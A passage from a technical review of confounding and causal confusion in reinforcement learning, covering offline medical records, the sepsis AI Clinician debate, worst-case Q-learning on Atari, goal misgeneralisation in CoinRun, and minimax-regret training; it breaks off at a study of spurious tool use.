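The model was retrained only on games in which it moved first, but it also improved when moving second. Its incoherence, measured as the distance between its play with and without the request to win, did not fall steadily. When the model moved first, this distance fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't refute the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit. But the experiment is better evidence that retraining improves play than that it does so by removing incoherence. Some of the recorded wins were also lucky, because the opponent played at random.

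A second experiment tested whether retraining corrects self-delusion. The model learned to open a padlock with 15 switches from experts who knew the code, part of which changed from game to game. It became far too confident that its own guesses would open the lock. After training on its own attempts, labelled with whether they had worked, its error in predicting success fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on a KL measure. But the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so it mostly got better at recognizing when it had failed. Unlike counterfactual teaching, this method needs no expert during retraining, but the model has to act and observe the results.

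Retraining cannot correct a request for the wrong goal. In the gambling example, if the requested return is always 10, the policy will train only on winning gambles in every round. Retraining can also be unstable when a policy learns to follow many different requests at once. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that label each attempt with whatever goal it reached, so that a lucky result becomes a demonstration of how to reach that goal. It proves that such methods come close to optimal behaviour when the environment is close enough to deterministic. In some random environments, however, a tiny change in the probabilities can cause a sudden change in how often the policy reaches its goals.

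Russo connects retraining with online reinforcement learning. If a program gathers new attempts after every small update and trains only on the successes, its updates point in the same direction as those of REINFORCE, a classic online algorithm.

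## Logged decisions whose reasons were not recorded

The gambling record misled a return-conditioned policy even though it left nothing out. Offline learners also go wrong because the person who made the recorded decisions saw something that the record omits. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to the patients who look sickest, and the hospital records the treatment and the outcome but not how sick each patient looked. In these invented figures for 1,000 patients, the drug helps severe and mild cases alike:

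| Condition (not recorded) | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 320 | 208 (65%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Mild | 80 | 72 (90%) | 520 | 442 (85%) |
| All patients | 400 | 280 (70%) | 600 | 474 (79%) |

A learner that has only the bottom row will withhold the drug, because untreated patients survived more often. Applied to data that include the severity of each case, the adjustment formula gives 80% survival if everyone gets the drug and 67% if nobody does. An imitator that copied the doctors' overall rate would treat a random 40% of patients, and 72% of all patients would survive, compared with 67% under the learner that tried to maximize reward.

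Hospitals cannot always fix this by recording more, because recording every relevant factor can be expensive or even impossible (*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, 2026). The bias can also make a treatment look better than it is. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) imagine doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthy patients. These patients are better nourished and would recover without the drug, so it appears to have caused their recoveries.

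### The casino with two payout rates

Their main example is a casino with two slot machines. The casino has learned that a player's choice depends on whether the player is drunk and whether the machine's lights are blinking. A sober player picks machine 1 when the lights are off and machine 2 when they blink, and a drunk player does the reverse. Players don't know this about themselves. All four combinations are equally common, and the machines can detect drunkenness, so the casino sets a different chance of winning for each:

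| | Sober, lights off | Sober, blinking | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10% (chosen) | 50% | 40% | 20% (chosen) |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10% (chosen) | 20% (chosen) | 40% |

In ordinary play, people who choose machine 1 win 10% or 20% of the time depending on the situation, for an average of 15%, and the same is true of machine 2. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, and an inspector checks this by sending random players to random machines. Each machine then pays out at the average rate in its row, (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30%, so the casino passes.

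Neither set of figures shows a player how to win more. Ordinary play gives 15% for both machines and random assignment gives 30% for both. But the two together contain the answer. When the inspector assigns machine 1 at random, half the players would have chosen it anyway, and they win 15% of the time. Let p be the winning rate of the other half, who wanted machine 2. Then

0.30 = ½ × 0.15 + ½ × p, so p = 0.45.

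A player who notices which machine they are about to choose, and then plays the other one, wins 45% of the time. The first inclination is useful because drunkenness and the lights produced it, so it carries information about causes the player cannot observe. In this casino, the machine the player did not first want is better in all four situations, so even a player who knew the whole table could not win more often.

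Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl turn this into a general rule. An ordinary bandit algorithm looks for the action a with the highest E[Y | do(a)], where Y is the payout. Their rule is to choose the action with the highest E[Y_a | x], the average payout from doing a on occasions when the player was inclined to do x. When a = x, this is the average payout for x in ordinary play. For any other action, the learner can estimate it by interrupting players who are about to do x and having them try a instead.

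They tested the rule in 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 plays each. Regret is how much less a player wins in total than someone who knows the hidden situation and always picks the better machine. The second casino in the table has different payouts. Machine 1 does better there under ordinary play (40% against 15%), while machine 2 does slightly better under random assignment (37.5% against 35%).

| Method | Regret, first casino | Regret, second casino |
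|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Thompson sampling with the inclination as an input | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| The same, starting from the records of ordinary play | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Plain Thompson sampling did no better than tossing a coin in the first casino, where a coin loses 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 per play, or 150 in all. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes, its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of plays. Most of the improvement came from using the inclination. The records helped further, because they already contained the payouts for following it and left only the payouts for going against it to be learned. (The last method also favoured whichever machine looked better early on, so the records may not deserve all the credit for its lead.)

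The researchers designed this simulation to make the point. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) remarked that nobody had validated the method on realistic data. The method also requires the decision-maker to have an inclination that responds to the hidden cause. A program that replaces a doctor has none, but a hospital could ask the doctor which treatment they intend to give, enter the answer into the program, and then show the doctor the program's advice.

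### What confounded records can still establish

If a learner can neither observe an inclination nor experiment, the records may be compatible with very different treatment effects. Take the clinic from the first section, where physicians gave treatment 1 to the younger 80% of patients. With Δ = 0.1, 37.5% of these recovered, and nobody on treatment 0 did. Bareinboim and colleagues describe another clinic that would produce the same records. Its physicians give treatment 1 to a random 80% of patients, treatment 1 cures 37.5% of whoever gets it, and treatment 0 cures nobody. Giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients in the original clinic and none in the other. A learner that sees only treatments and outcomes cannot tell which clinic it is in, however many records it has.

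It can still rule some answers out. Suppose doctors treated 40% of patients and 70% of those survived, as in the hospital table. If the hospital treated everyone, the 40% would fare as they did before, which contributes 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to the survival rate. The records contain no information about how the other 60% would have fared with the drug. Let q be the unknown share of them who would have survived. Then

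P(y | do(x)) = P(x, y) + (1 − P(x)) × q.

Since q lies between 0 and 1,

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x).

If everyone were treated, the survival rate would therefore be between 0.28 and 0.28 + 0.6 = 0.88. The same steps give a range of 0.474 to 0.874 if nobody were treated. The true values, 0.80 and 0.67, fall within these ranges. The economist Charles Manski published the bounds in 1990, and Bareinboim and colleagues note that nobody can tighten them without further assumptions or other data. More records of the same kind make the estimates of the two ends more precise but don't bring the ends closer together, because the width of each range is the share of people who did not get the option being evaluated.

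The bounds alone are never enough to identify the best action, because the ranges for any two actions always overlap. In the hospital example, the drug's effect on survival could be anything from −59 to +41 percentage points.

Extra knowledge can narrow the range, sometimes to a single number. Suppose the drug affects survival only by changing some measured quantity w, such as a hormone level, and the hidden severity affects the choice of drug and survival but has no direct effect on w. The front-door formula then gives the exact answer:

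P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) P(x′)

The first factor is the drug's unconfounded effect on w. The inner sum is the effect of w on survival, adjusted for the treatment x′ the patient received. However, severe illness affects most things a hospital can measure, so the assumption about w will often fail in medicine.

Another approach replaces the hidden cause with recorded signals that correlate with it. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues tried this in three simulated tasks. In one, the recorded bids for advertisements depended on how valuable each user was, which the learner could not see. Adjusting for the substitute signals gave better policies than standard offline learning, and the advantage grew as the confounding got stronger. The tasks were designed to contain good substitutes, so the results don't show how often real records contain them.

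### Q-learning that assumes the worst

The bounds above cover a single decision. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend them to long sequences of decisions and to learning from images. Their starting point is Q-learning, which estimates the action value Q(s, a) by repeatedly moving it towards a target. If the record shows that somebody took action a in situation s, received reward r and reached situation s′, the target is

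r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′),

where γ, slightly less than 1, discounts later rewards. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network trained in this way. Hidden confounding biases this target.

Li and colleagues' change is to update the values of all the actions from each record, including those the demonstrator did not take. The action taken gets the ordinary target. Every other action gets the worst case: the smallest possible reward, r_min, followed by a move to the worst situation in the game. Averaged over many records, the value of an action becomes

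Q(s, a) = P(a | s) × [average reward after a + γ × average of max_a′ Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − P(a | s)) × [r_min + γ min_s′ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)].

P(a | s) is how often the demonstrator took a in situation s. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the formula reduces to P(x, y), the lower bound from the previous section. In general, the best policy's value is always at least as high as the value the formula gives. The program estimates the worst next situation by sampling situations at random and taking the one with the lowest estimated value.

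The game Pong illustrates the benefit. The demonstrator hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and cannot return it. If the recordings hide the opponent, centre shots look better than they are. The new rule gives mostly the worst-case value to a shot that the demonstrator only sometimes plays from a given visible position. The trained policy instead learned to place the ball in the corners, where the game's built-in opponent cannot reach it.

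The tests used 12 Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, while the learners saw a version with parts masked. Three DQNs served as baselines. One learned by playing the masked game itself, and two learned from the demonstrator, one of them with a memory. Each score is an average over five training runs of a million steps, rounded here:

| Game | Hidden from the learner | Demonstrator | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrations | DQN with memory, demonstrations | Worst-case method |
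|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Score, lives | 232 | 44 | 38 | 59 | 283 |
| Asterix | Score, lives | 3,081 | 650 | 429 | 479 | 2,587 |
| Boxing | Score, time, right half of the ring | 89 | −1 | −10 | −7 | 72 |
| Breakout | Score, lives | 219 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 131 |
| Chopper Command | Score, lives, radar | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,076 | 1,116 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | Score, gopher's tunnel | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 486 | 7,327 |
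| Kung-Fu Master | Score, lives | 35,400 | 12,416 | 13,674 | 6,526 | 44,196 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Score, lives | 2,317 | 1,192 | 882 | 787 | 1,748 |
| Pong | Score, opponent | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20 | 21 |
| Q*bert | Colour | 4,421 | 323 | 209 | 254 | 4,459 |
| Road Runner | Score, lives, scenery | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 484 | 27,414 |
| Seaquest | Score, lives | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 165 | 980 |

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the worst-case method averaged 1.04 and the baselines averaged between 0.09 and 0.13. The worst-case method beat the demonstrator in seven games. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the demonstrator itself relied on irrelevant parts of the screen.

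The method works very well in these games, but the comparison doesn't show that it works by removing confounding. In Breakout the mask hides only the score and the remaining lives, which a player hardly needs, yet the DQN trained on demonstrations scored 1 against the demonstrator's 219. Hidden confounding is an unlikely explanation for such a complete failure. More likely, ordinary Q-learning overestimates the value of actions that rarely occur in its data, which happens even when nothing is hidden. The worst-case rule also corrects this, because it gives low values to actions that the demonstrator rarely took. The baselines included neither a cloned policy nor an offline method such as CQL, which also penalises untried actions. Either would have helped separate the two explanations. Training also stopped too early for the DQN that played for itself, since Li and colleagues report that its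 scores usually began to rise only after three million steps.

The rule also favours whatever the demonstrator did most often, which is safe only if the demonstrator usually chose well for the learner's purposes. In the hospital, the lower bounds on survival are 0.28 for treating everyone and 0.474 for treating nobody, so a learner that maximises the lower bound withholds the drug. The bound holds, since 67% of patients survive without the drug, but withholding it is still the worse action.

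The worst cases also accumulate over long tasks. If the demonstrator takes the learner's preferred action nine times in ten at every step, then after ten steps only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the weight is on the recorded data. A policy can still play well when the bounds are this loose if the bounds happen to rank the actions correctly, as they seem to have done in the games.

When Li and colleagues repeated the tests with a stronger demonstrator, the method averaged 0.55 of the demonstrator's score. It failed completely at Boxing because this demonstrator fights in the right half of the ring, which the mask covered. With the left half covered instead, the method reached the maximum score of 100. The learner needs some recordings of good play in the part of the game it can see. The data were slightly better than a pure record of the demonstrator, since the detailed version of the algorithm replaces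 some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that training larger models on more confounded data will not improve performance and may amplify the bias. The experiments on the 12 games did not vary the size of the network, so they don't test this conclusion. The argument from the two clinics supports the point about data, but a larger network might still do better, for example by finding signs of the hidden cause in inputs that a small network ignores.

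### Learning to treat sepsis from hospital records

The best-known real case is the treatment of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection. Patients in intensive care often need intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and doctors disagree about the doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy called the AI Clinician on past cases. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the system analysed the records of 96,000 US patients. The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 situations. The policy chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not.

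Komorowski and colleagues estimated that their best learned policy was better than the doctors' decisions. But in most of the 500 models they built, a policy of giving no drugs at all also outperformed the doctors in the same evaluation. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) took this strange result as a warning in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

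The hospital table shows how this can happen. The evaluation estimated a new policy's value from old records using importance sampling, which gives most weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. It therefore judges a policy of treating nobody only on untreated patients, 79% of whom survived. Since 75.4% of all patients survived under the doctors' decisions, treating nobody appears to be an improvement, although it would lower survival to 67%. If the records had included severity, the weights would have corrected for it.

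Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the system with 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. One patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period, and the learned policy recommended no treatment. Their explanation is that very sick patients often die despite good care, so the policy learned to associate treatment with death and avoided it. They also found a problem with summarizing the data in four-hour blocks. If a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same block, the summary can show normal pressure together with a vasopressor, and the model may learn that patients with normal pressure need the drug. This is a different kind of confusion, because the summary does not preserve the order of cause and effect.

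Their reproduction was not exact. They did not have the original code, used one-hour blocks, and included only patients who had received both treatments. A single chart also can't show how often the policy errs. So their results are good evidence that the approach can fail in this way, but weaker evidence about the original policy.

Komorowski and colleagues defend the AI Clinician by arguing that the best treatment for sepsis is uncertain and that current practice probably harms some patients, so following the doctors is not a safe default either. After several published critiques, the team gave a fuller account in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), and maintained that the system had shown how reinforcement learning can produce useful recommendations from intensive care data. They had also tested the policy on a separate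 database, which is a good test for overfitting but a poor one for hidden confounding, because doctors in other hospitals also give the sickest patients the most treatment.

In a recent audit, *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) note that doctors often stop vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care, and that the records don't label this decision. High blood lactate is a sign of severe shock, for which guidelines recommend more support. But in the records, very high lactate often comes just before doctors withdraw support.

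Ren and Liao trained a Decision Transformer on MIMIC-III, then changed only the lactate values in its inputs. As lactate rose, the recommended treatment fell by about 15% before partly recovering. A second model, which was not given past doses and used a cautious form of Q-learning, steadily increased treatment by about 10%. The Decision Transformer scored better on the standard measures, with an error of 0.0098 in predicting the doctors' doses, compared with 0.0742 for the second model, and an estimated value of 65.29, compared with 63.43. Both measures come from the same confounded records, so a model scores better on them if it reproduces the doctors' withdrawals of treatment.

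The audit reveals a dangerous pattern but doesn't prove what caused it. Ren and Liao had no labels for comfort care, so they could not check whether the pattern disappears when those patients are removed. The models also differ in several ways, which makes the effect of any one change hard to isolate. The second model reweights the data using the probability of each recorded dose given the patient's measurements, which cannot correct for a decision that isn't reflected in those measurements. Hiding past doses may have mattered more, since a model with access to them can continue a withdrawal of treatment that has already begun. Agreement with guidelines also doesn't show that more patients would survive.

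No study in this literature has yet shown that a learned dosing policy saves lives. Ren and Liao describe clinical use as still far from reality, and *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis therapy, calls for attention to causal factors and for prospective evaluation before any deployment. The evidence is better for programs that only raise an alarm. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of one such program covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. The hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. This comparison may be confounded, because clinicians decided which alerts to act on.

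### Adding some experience to the records

Some learners have confounded records and can also try actions themselves. Researchers usually assume that the data a learner gathers by acting has no hidden confounding, though this has exceptions. The learner can ignore the records, pool them with its own trials, or use them only to compute bounds. Bareinboim and colleagues compare these options in the clinic, with 5,000 records and 10,000 new trials.

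The learner that ignores the records uses a standard method called UCB, for upper confidence bound. For each action it takes the average reward so far and adds a margin that shrinks as trials accumulate:

UCB(a) = average reward of a + √(log(1/δ) / (2N(a))),

where N(a) is the number of trials of a, and δ, a permitted chance of error, falls over time. It then takes the action with the highest total, which makes it try any action that might still turn out to be the best.

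Pooling the records with new trials was the worst option. With Δ = 0.1, treatment 0 is better, but about 1,000 of the records are failures on it. Even after 1,000 new trials with 400 recoveries, its pooled average would be only 20%, below the 37.5% on record for treatment 1. The learner that pooled the data had not fully corrected this bias after 10,000 trials, while the learner that ignored the records quickly found the better treatment.

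The third learner runs UCB but keeps each action's score between the bounds l and r from the records, using min(max(UCB(a), l), r). With Δ = 0.3, treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 10%. The records give treatment 1 an upper bound of 0.3, which is below treatment 0's cure rate, so the learner dropped treatment 1 almost at once. With Δ = 0.1, the upper bound for treatment 1 is 0.5, which doesn't rule it out, and the learner did about as well as one without records.

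The upper bound P(x, y) + 1 − P(x) equals 1 minus the share of all records in which somebody took action x and failed. The bounds therefore eliminate an action if that share is larger than the failure rate of the best action. In the clinic, the best treatment fails 60% of the time. Failures on treatment 1 make up 70% of the records when Δ = 0.3 but only 50% when Δ = 0.1, so the bounds eliminate it only in the first case. A learner can use the records to rule out actions that people often took without success, but they are little help with actions that people rarely took.

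For two actions and T trials, ordinary UCB has a regret of at most 8 log(T)/Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ. If the bounds eliminate the worse action, the first term disappears. With Δ = 0.3 and 10,000 trials, the limit on regret then falls from about 247 lost recoveries to 1.3. If the bounds eliminate nothing, the limit is the same as without records, provided there were enough records to estimate the bounds accurately.

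Pooling the records with the learner's own trials is the best choice when nothing is hidden, because the records then count as additional trials. Once the learner starts to act, it can check for this by comparing each action's success rate in its own trials with the rate in the records. A clear difference means the records are confounded or conditions have since changed. Matching rates are weaker evidence, because a few trials may not reveal a moderate bias.

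For longer tasks, *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) uses confounded records to design extra rewards that guide an online learner, instead of training the policy on them directly. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) studies records that are biased because they come from a different environment. It relates their usefulness to how much the two environments differ and how well the recorded behaviour covers the situations the learner will meet.

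## Agents that act while they learn and are still confused

Hospital records mislead a learner because they leave out what the doctors saw. An agent that learns from its own actions shouldn't have this problem, since its inputs included whatever prompted those actions. Schulte and Poupart (2024) prove in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that such an agent can treat ordinary conditional probabilities as interventional ones.

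The proof starts from the order of events. A reward comes after the action, so it cannot have caused the action, and only a common cause can make their correlation misleading. In online learning, the policy that explores and the policy that the agent is learning use the same inputs, so the learner can see every cause of its own actions. And if the inputs o include all the causes of action a, then for any later outcome y,

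P(y | o, a) = P(y | o, do(a)).

This is because the action adds no information about its causes, as in the ice cream example once the seller knows the weather. The equality holds for both the reward and the next situation, so it also holds for action values, which combine the two.

In Schulte and Poupart's example, a hockey player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unfit, and each of these three conditions holds half the time. Players who learn from experience know their own health. They find that half of the close shots they take while healthy score, and deciding to shoot in that situation gives the same chance of a goal. A coach who sees only positions also observes that half of all close shots score, but only healthy players took them. If the coach ordered a close player of unknown health to shoot,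 the chance of a goal would be ½ × ½ = ¼. For a close player who had chosen not to shoot, the chance would be zero, because that player must be injured.

The result also covers an agent that sometimes tries random actions or trains on its own stored experience. It applies to records of other people's actions too, if the learner sees everything those people saw, as with recorded games of Go. Schulte and Poupart therefore restate the condition in the journal version, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), as a requirement that the learner be able to execute the policy that produced the data.

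The agent must know what drives its own choices. The casino players in the previous section learned from their own plays and were still misled, because they didn't know that drink and blinking lights affected them. A program that computes its actions from its inputs avoids this problem if those inputs include whatever it remembers. The agent must also have tried the action. The hockey player never shoots while injured, so the player's experience contains no information about such shots.

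### Exploring too narrowly

Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, show that agents can be causally confused even when they learn online. They study how an agent can identify the causal structure of a Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment, in which the next situation and the reward depend only on the present situation and the action. Whether the agent succeeds depends largely on the policy that collects the data. If that policy explores too little, many algorithms learn to rely on spurious correlations, and Lyle and colleagues report that even a mild distribution shift can then cause catastrophic failure.

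Some of the algorithms that failed have PAC-MDP guarantees, which are proofs that, with high probability, an algorithm acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. But these guarantees apply only to reward in the training environment, where a confused policy may do almost as well as any other.

Lyle proposed a traffic task that illustrates the problem, and Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) later extended it in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* An agent drives along a row of squares behind other vehicles and must cross a traffic light to reach its goal. The rules "stop when the vehicle in front stops" and "stop at a red light" usually lead to the same action. They differ when the agent is first in the queue at a red light. An agent that explores at random may rarely get there, but an agent that treats the two rules as competing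 hypotheses would go there on purpose. Lyle and colleagues propose an exploration strategy of this general kind, which tests causal hypotheses by interacting with the environment. It avoided confusion better than existing methods in a range of tasks.

An earlier paper, *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020), builds the same idea into a definition. It defines an environment's causal graph as the one that gives the smallest prediction error under the worst policy:

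G* = argmin_G max_π L(G, π)

Here L(G, π) is the error of a model based on graph G when policy π collects the data. Suppose an agent reaches a certain state only by making ten correct choices in a row between left and right. A random policy gets there in one episode in 1,024. A model that relies on a spurious feature and is wrong only in that state therefore fails in about 0.1% of random episodes, but in every episode under a policy that always goes there. So acting at random doesn't guarantee that an agent explores widely enough.

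### A habit that creates its own evidence

An agent's policy can also produce the spurious correlation. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and illustrate it with a maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must go to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent can remember the signal, and at first it has to, because it moves at random and its position doesn't indicate the colour. Once trained, however, it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. Its position then indicates the right goal, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

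Suau and colleagues trained agents with a standard online algorithm, then added ice to the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. Average return fell because the agents could no longer choose the correct goal, even though the ice put them only in positions they could have reached in the original maze.

Training doesn't prevent this because relying on position loses the agent little reward. Suppose the agent still strays onto the wrong path in 2% of episodes. Ignoring step penalties, a rule based on position then earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 per episode, while remembering the signal earns 1. As the agent explores less, the difference shrinks towards zero, and so does the incentive to remember. But if someone placed the agent on a path at random, the rule based on position would earn 0 on average.

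The signal is a common cause of the agent's position and of which goal gives a reward. It affects the position because the policy responds to it. This is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's proof, because a learner that keeps the whole history among its inputs still has the right probabilities. The error arises when the learner drops an input that its current policy has made redundant.

Suau and colleagues explain several earlier findings in the same way. When the policy is fixed and the environment is predictable, an agent can infer the rest of the situation from a timer, its own posture or its last few actions. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes policy confounding from the confounding in imitation learning, where the agent does not help create the correlation.

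### CoinRun: the coin or the end of the level

In other cases, the environment itself contains the correlation. CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

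Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. After a distribution shift, an agent keeps its skills but behaves as if it had a different objective from the one it was rewarded for, even though the reward function was correct throughout. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

The success rate with moved coins can hide the problem, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the trained agent may have been better than the baseline at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin, and after passing it, the agent kept moving right.

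When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and more variation helped further. The incentive to seek the coin was small, since an agent that ignored it and missed it in 45% of the varied levels would lose only 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9% of the available reward.

The coin's training positions don't have to cover the whole level either. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level also collected coins placed anywhere else. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the upper right corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

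To see what the CoinRun agents had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues separately examined the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases. So the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

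In one of their mazes, the agent was rewarded during training for reaching a yellow line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but the training data don't determine which choice was right, because nothing in them showed whether colour or shape mattered.

Another maze contains keys and chests. Opening a chest takes one key and is the only way to earn a reward. The agent trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When it was tested with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Keys help to cause the reward, but only while there are chests left to open.

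### What acting can and cannot identify

Agents that learn from their own current actions can still learn spurious correlations, even though they estimate P(r | s, do(a)) directly. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that knowing the effect of an action is not enough to understand the whole process that generates the data.

CoinRun shows what is missing. Let x be the agent's position and c the coin's. Training provides good estimates of

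E[R | x, c, do(run right)]

for the positions x that the agent visits, but only for c = end of level. The agent is correct that running right in those levels leads to a reward. It could be wrong about why, because "touching the coin pays" and "reaching the end pays" predict the same rewards. The agent's own moves vary x and the action, but the program that generates the levels sets c. Finding out which explanation is right would mean changing c, which is an intervention on the coin.

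Schulte and Poupart's result is therefore compatible with that of Lyle and colleagues. By acting, an agent can learn the effect of an action in the situations it visits, but not which feature of those situations made the action rewarding. Acting rules out a hidden common cause of action and reward, and it can reveal an effect that the agent has mistaken for a cause, such as the ice cream wrappers in the bin. A feature that merely coincides with the cause is harder to detect. In the traffic task, the agent can separate the two by going somewhere new, but in CoinRun the coin is at the end of every training level, so further exploration would not help and someone has to supply different levels.

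### Choosing levels that expose the mistake

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) generalises this problem as goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The paper proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that optimises the wrong goal. A designer who knew both goals could add levels where they lead to different behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues did, but often nobody knows in advance which wrong goal an agent will learn.

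In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose using the agent's failures to select its training levels. Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese worth 1 point, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of them. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99 if it never finds the cheese in the other 1%. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at this one. In general, let α be the share of training levels in which the wrong goal leads to clearly worse behaviour, and let ε be the largest shortfall from the best average at which training can stop. If α ≤ ε, training can stop at a policy that follows the wrong goal in every level.

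Their alternative uses regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible return in level θ:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected return. The mouse's average regret over the training mazes is only 0.01, but its regret is 1 in every maze where it misses the cheese. Minimax training searches for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which rules out this mouse. Because a policy can see which level it is in, it is possible to have zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and an average regret of at most ε over any mixture of levels it meets in use.

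In practice, a second program looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on those more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such methods with domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed distribution. One method, robust prioritised level replay, stores high-regret levels and reuses them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels. They tested the methods in three kinds of grid maze, one with cheese in the corner, one with cheese on a dish, and one with keys and chests.

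Domain randomisation produced the wrong behaviour unless the revealing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key mazes, or about 1% in the dish maze. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had needed no more than 2%. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when revealing levels made up 1% of training. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the true maximum return for each level, generalising well in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one revealing level in 100,000.

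Real training programs must estimate the maximum return, for example from the best return the agent has achieved so far. In the keys task, where an agent rarely achieves a high return by chance in the revealing levels, these estimates were so poor that ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. Replaying levels also cannot help if no training level is revealing, though ACCEL still succeeded when its changes could create such levels. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct even in rare and odd levels, where a designer's reward function is most likely to be wrong.

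Many systems now go through several training stages, each of which may favour different goals. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained agents with over 100 pipelines and evaluated each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They treat the problem as predicting how an agent will behave in new environments from its training pipeline.

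### A cue that triggers the wrong tool

Language-model agents also learn by acting, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found a similar fault in how they choose tools. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running Python code. Every factual question carried an irrelevant cue, such as a label imitating an entry in a web index. The researchers then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the cue and counted how often it searched the web:

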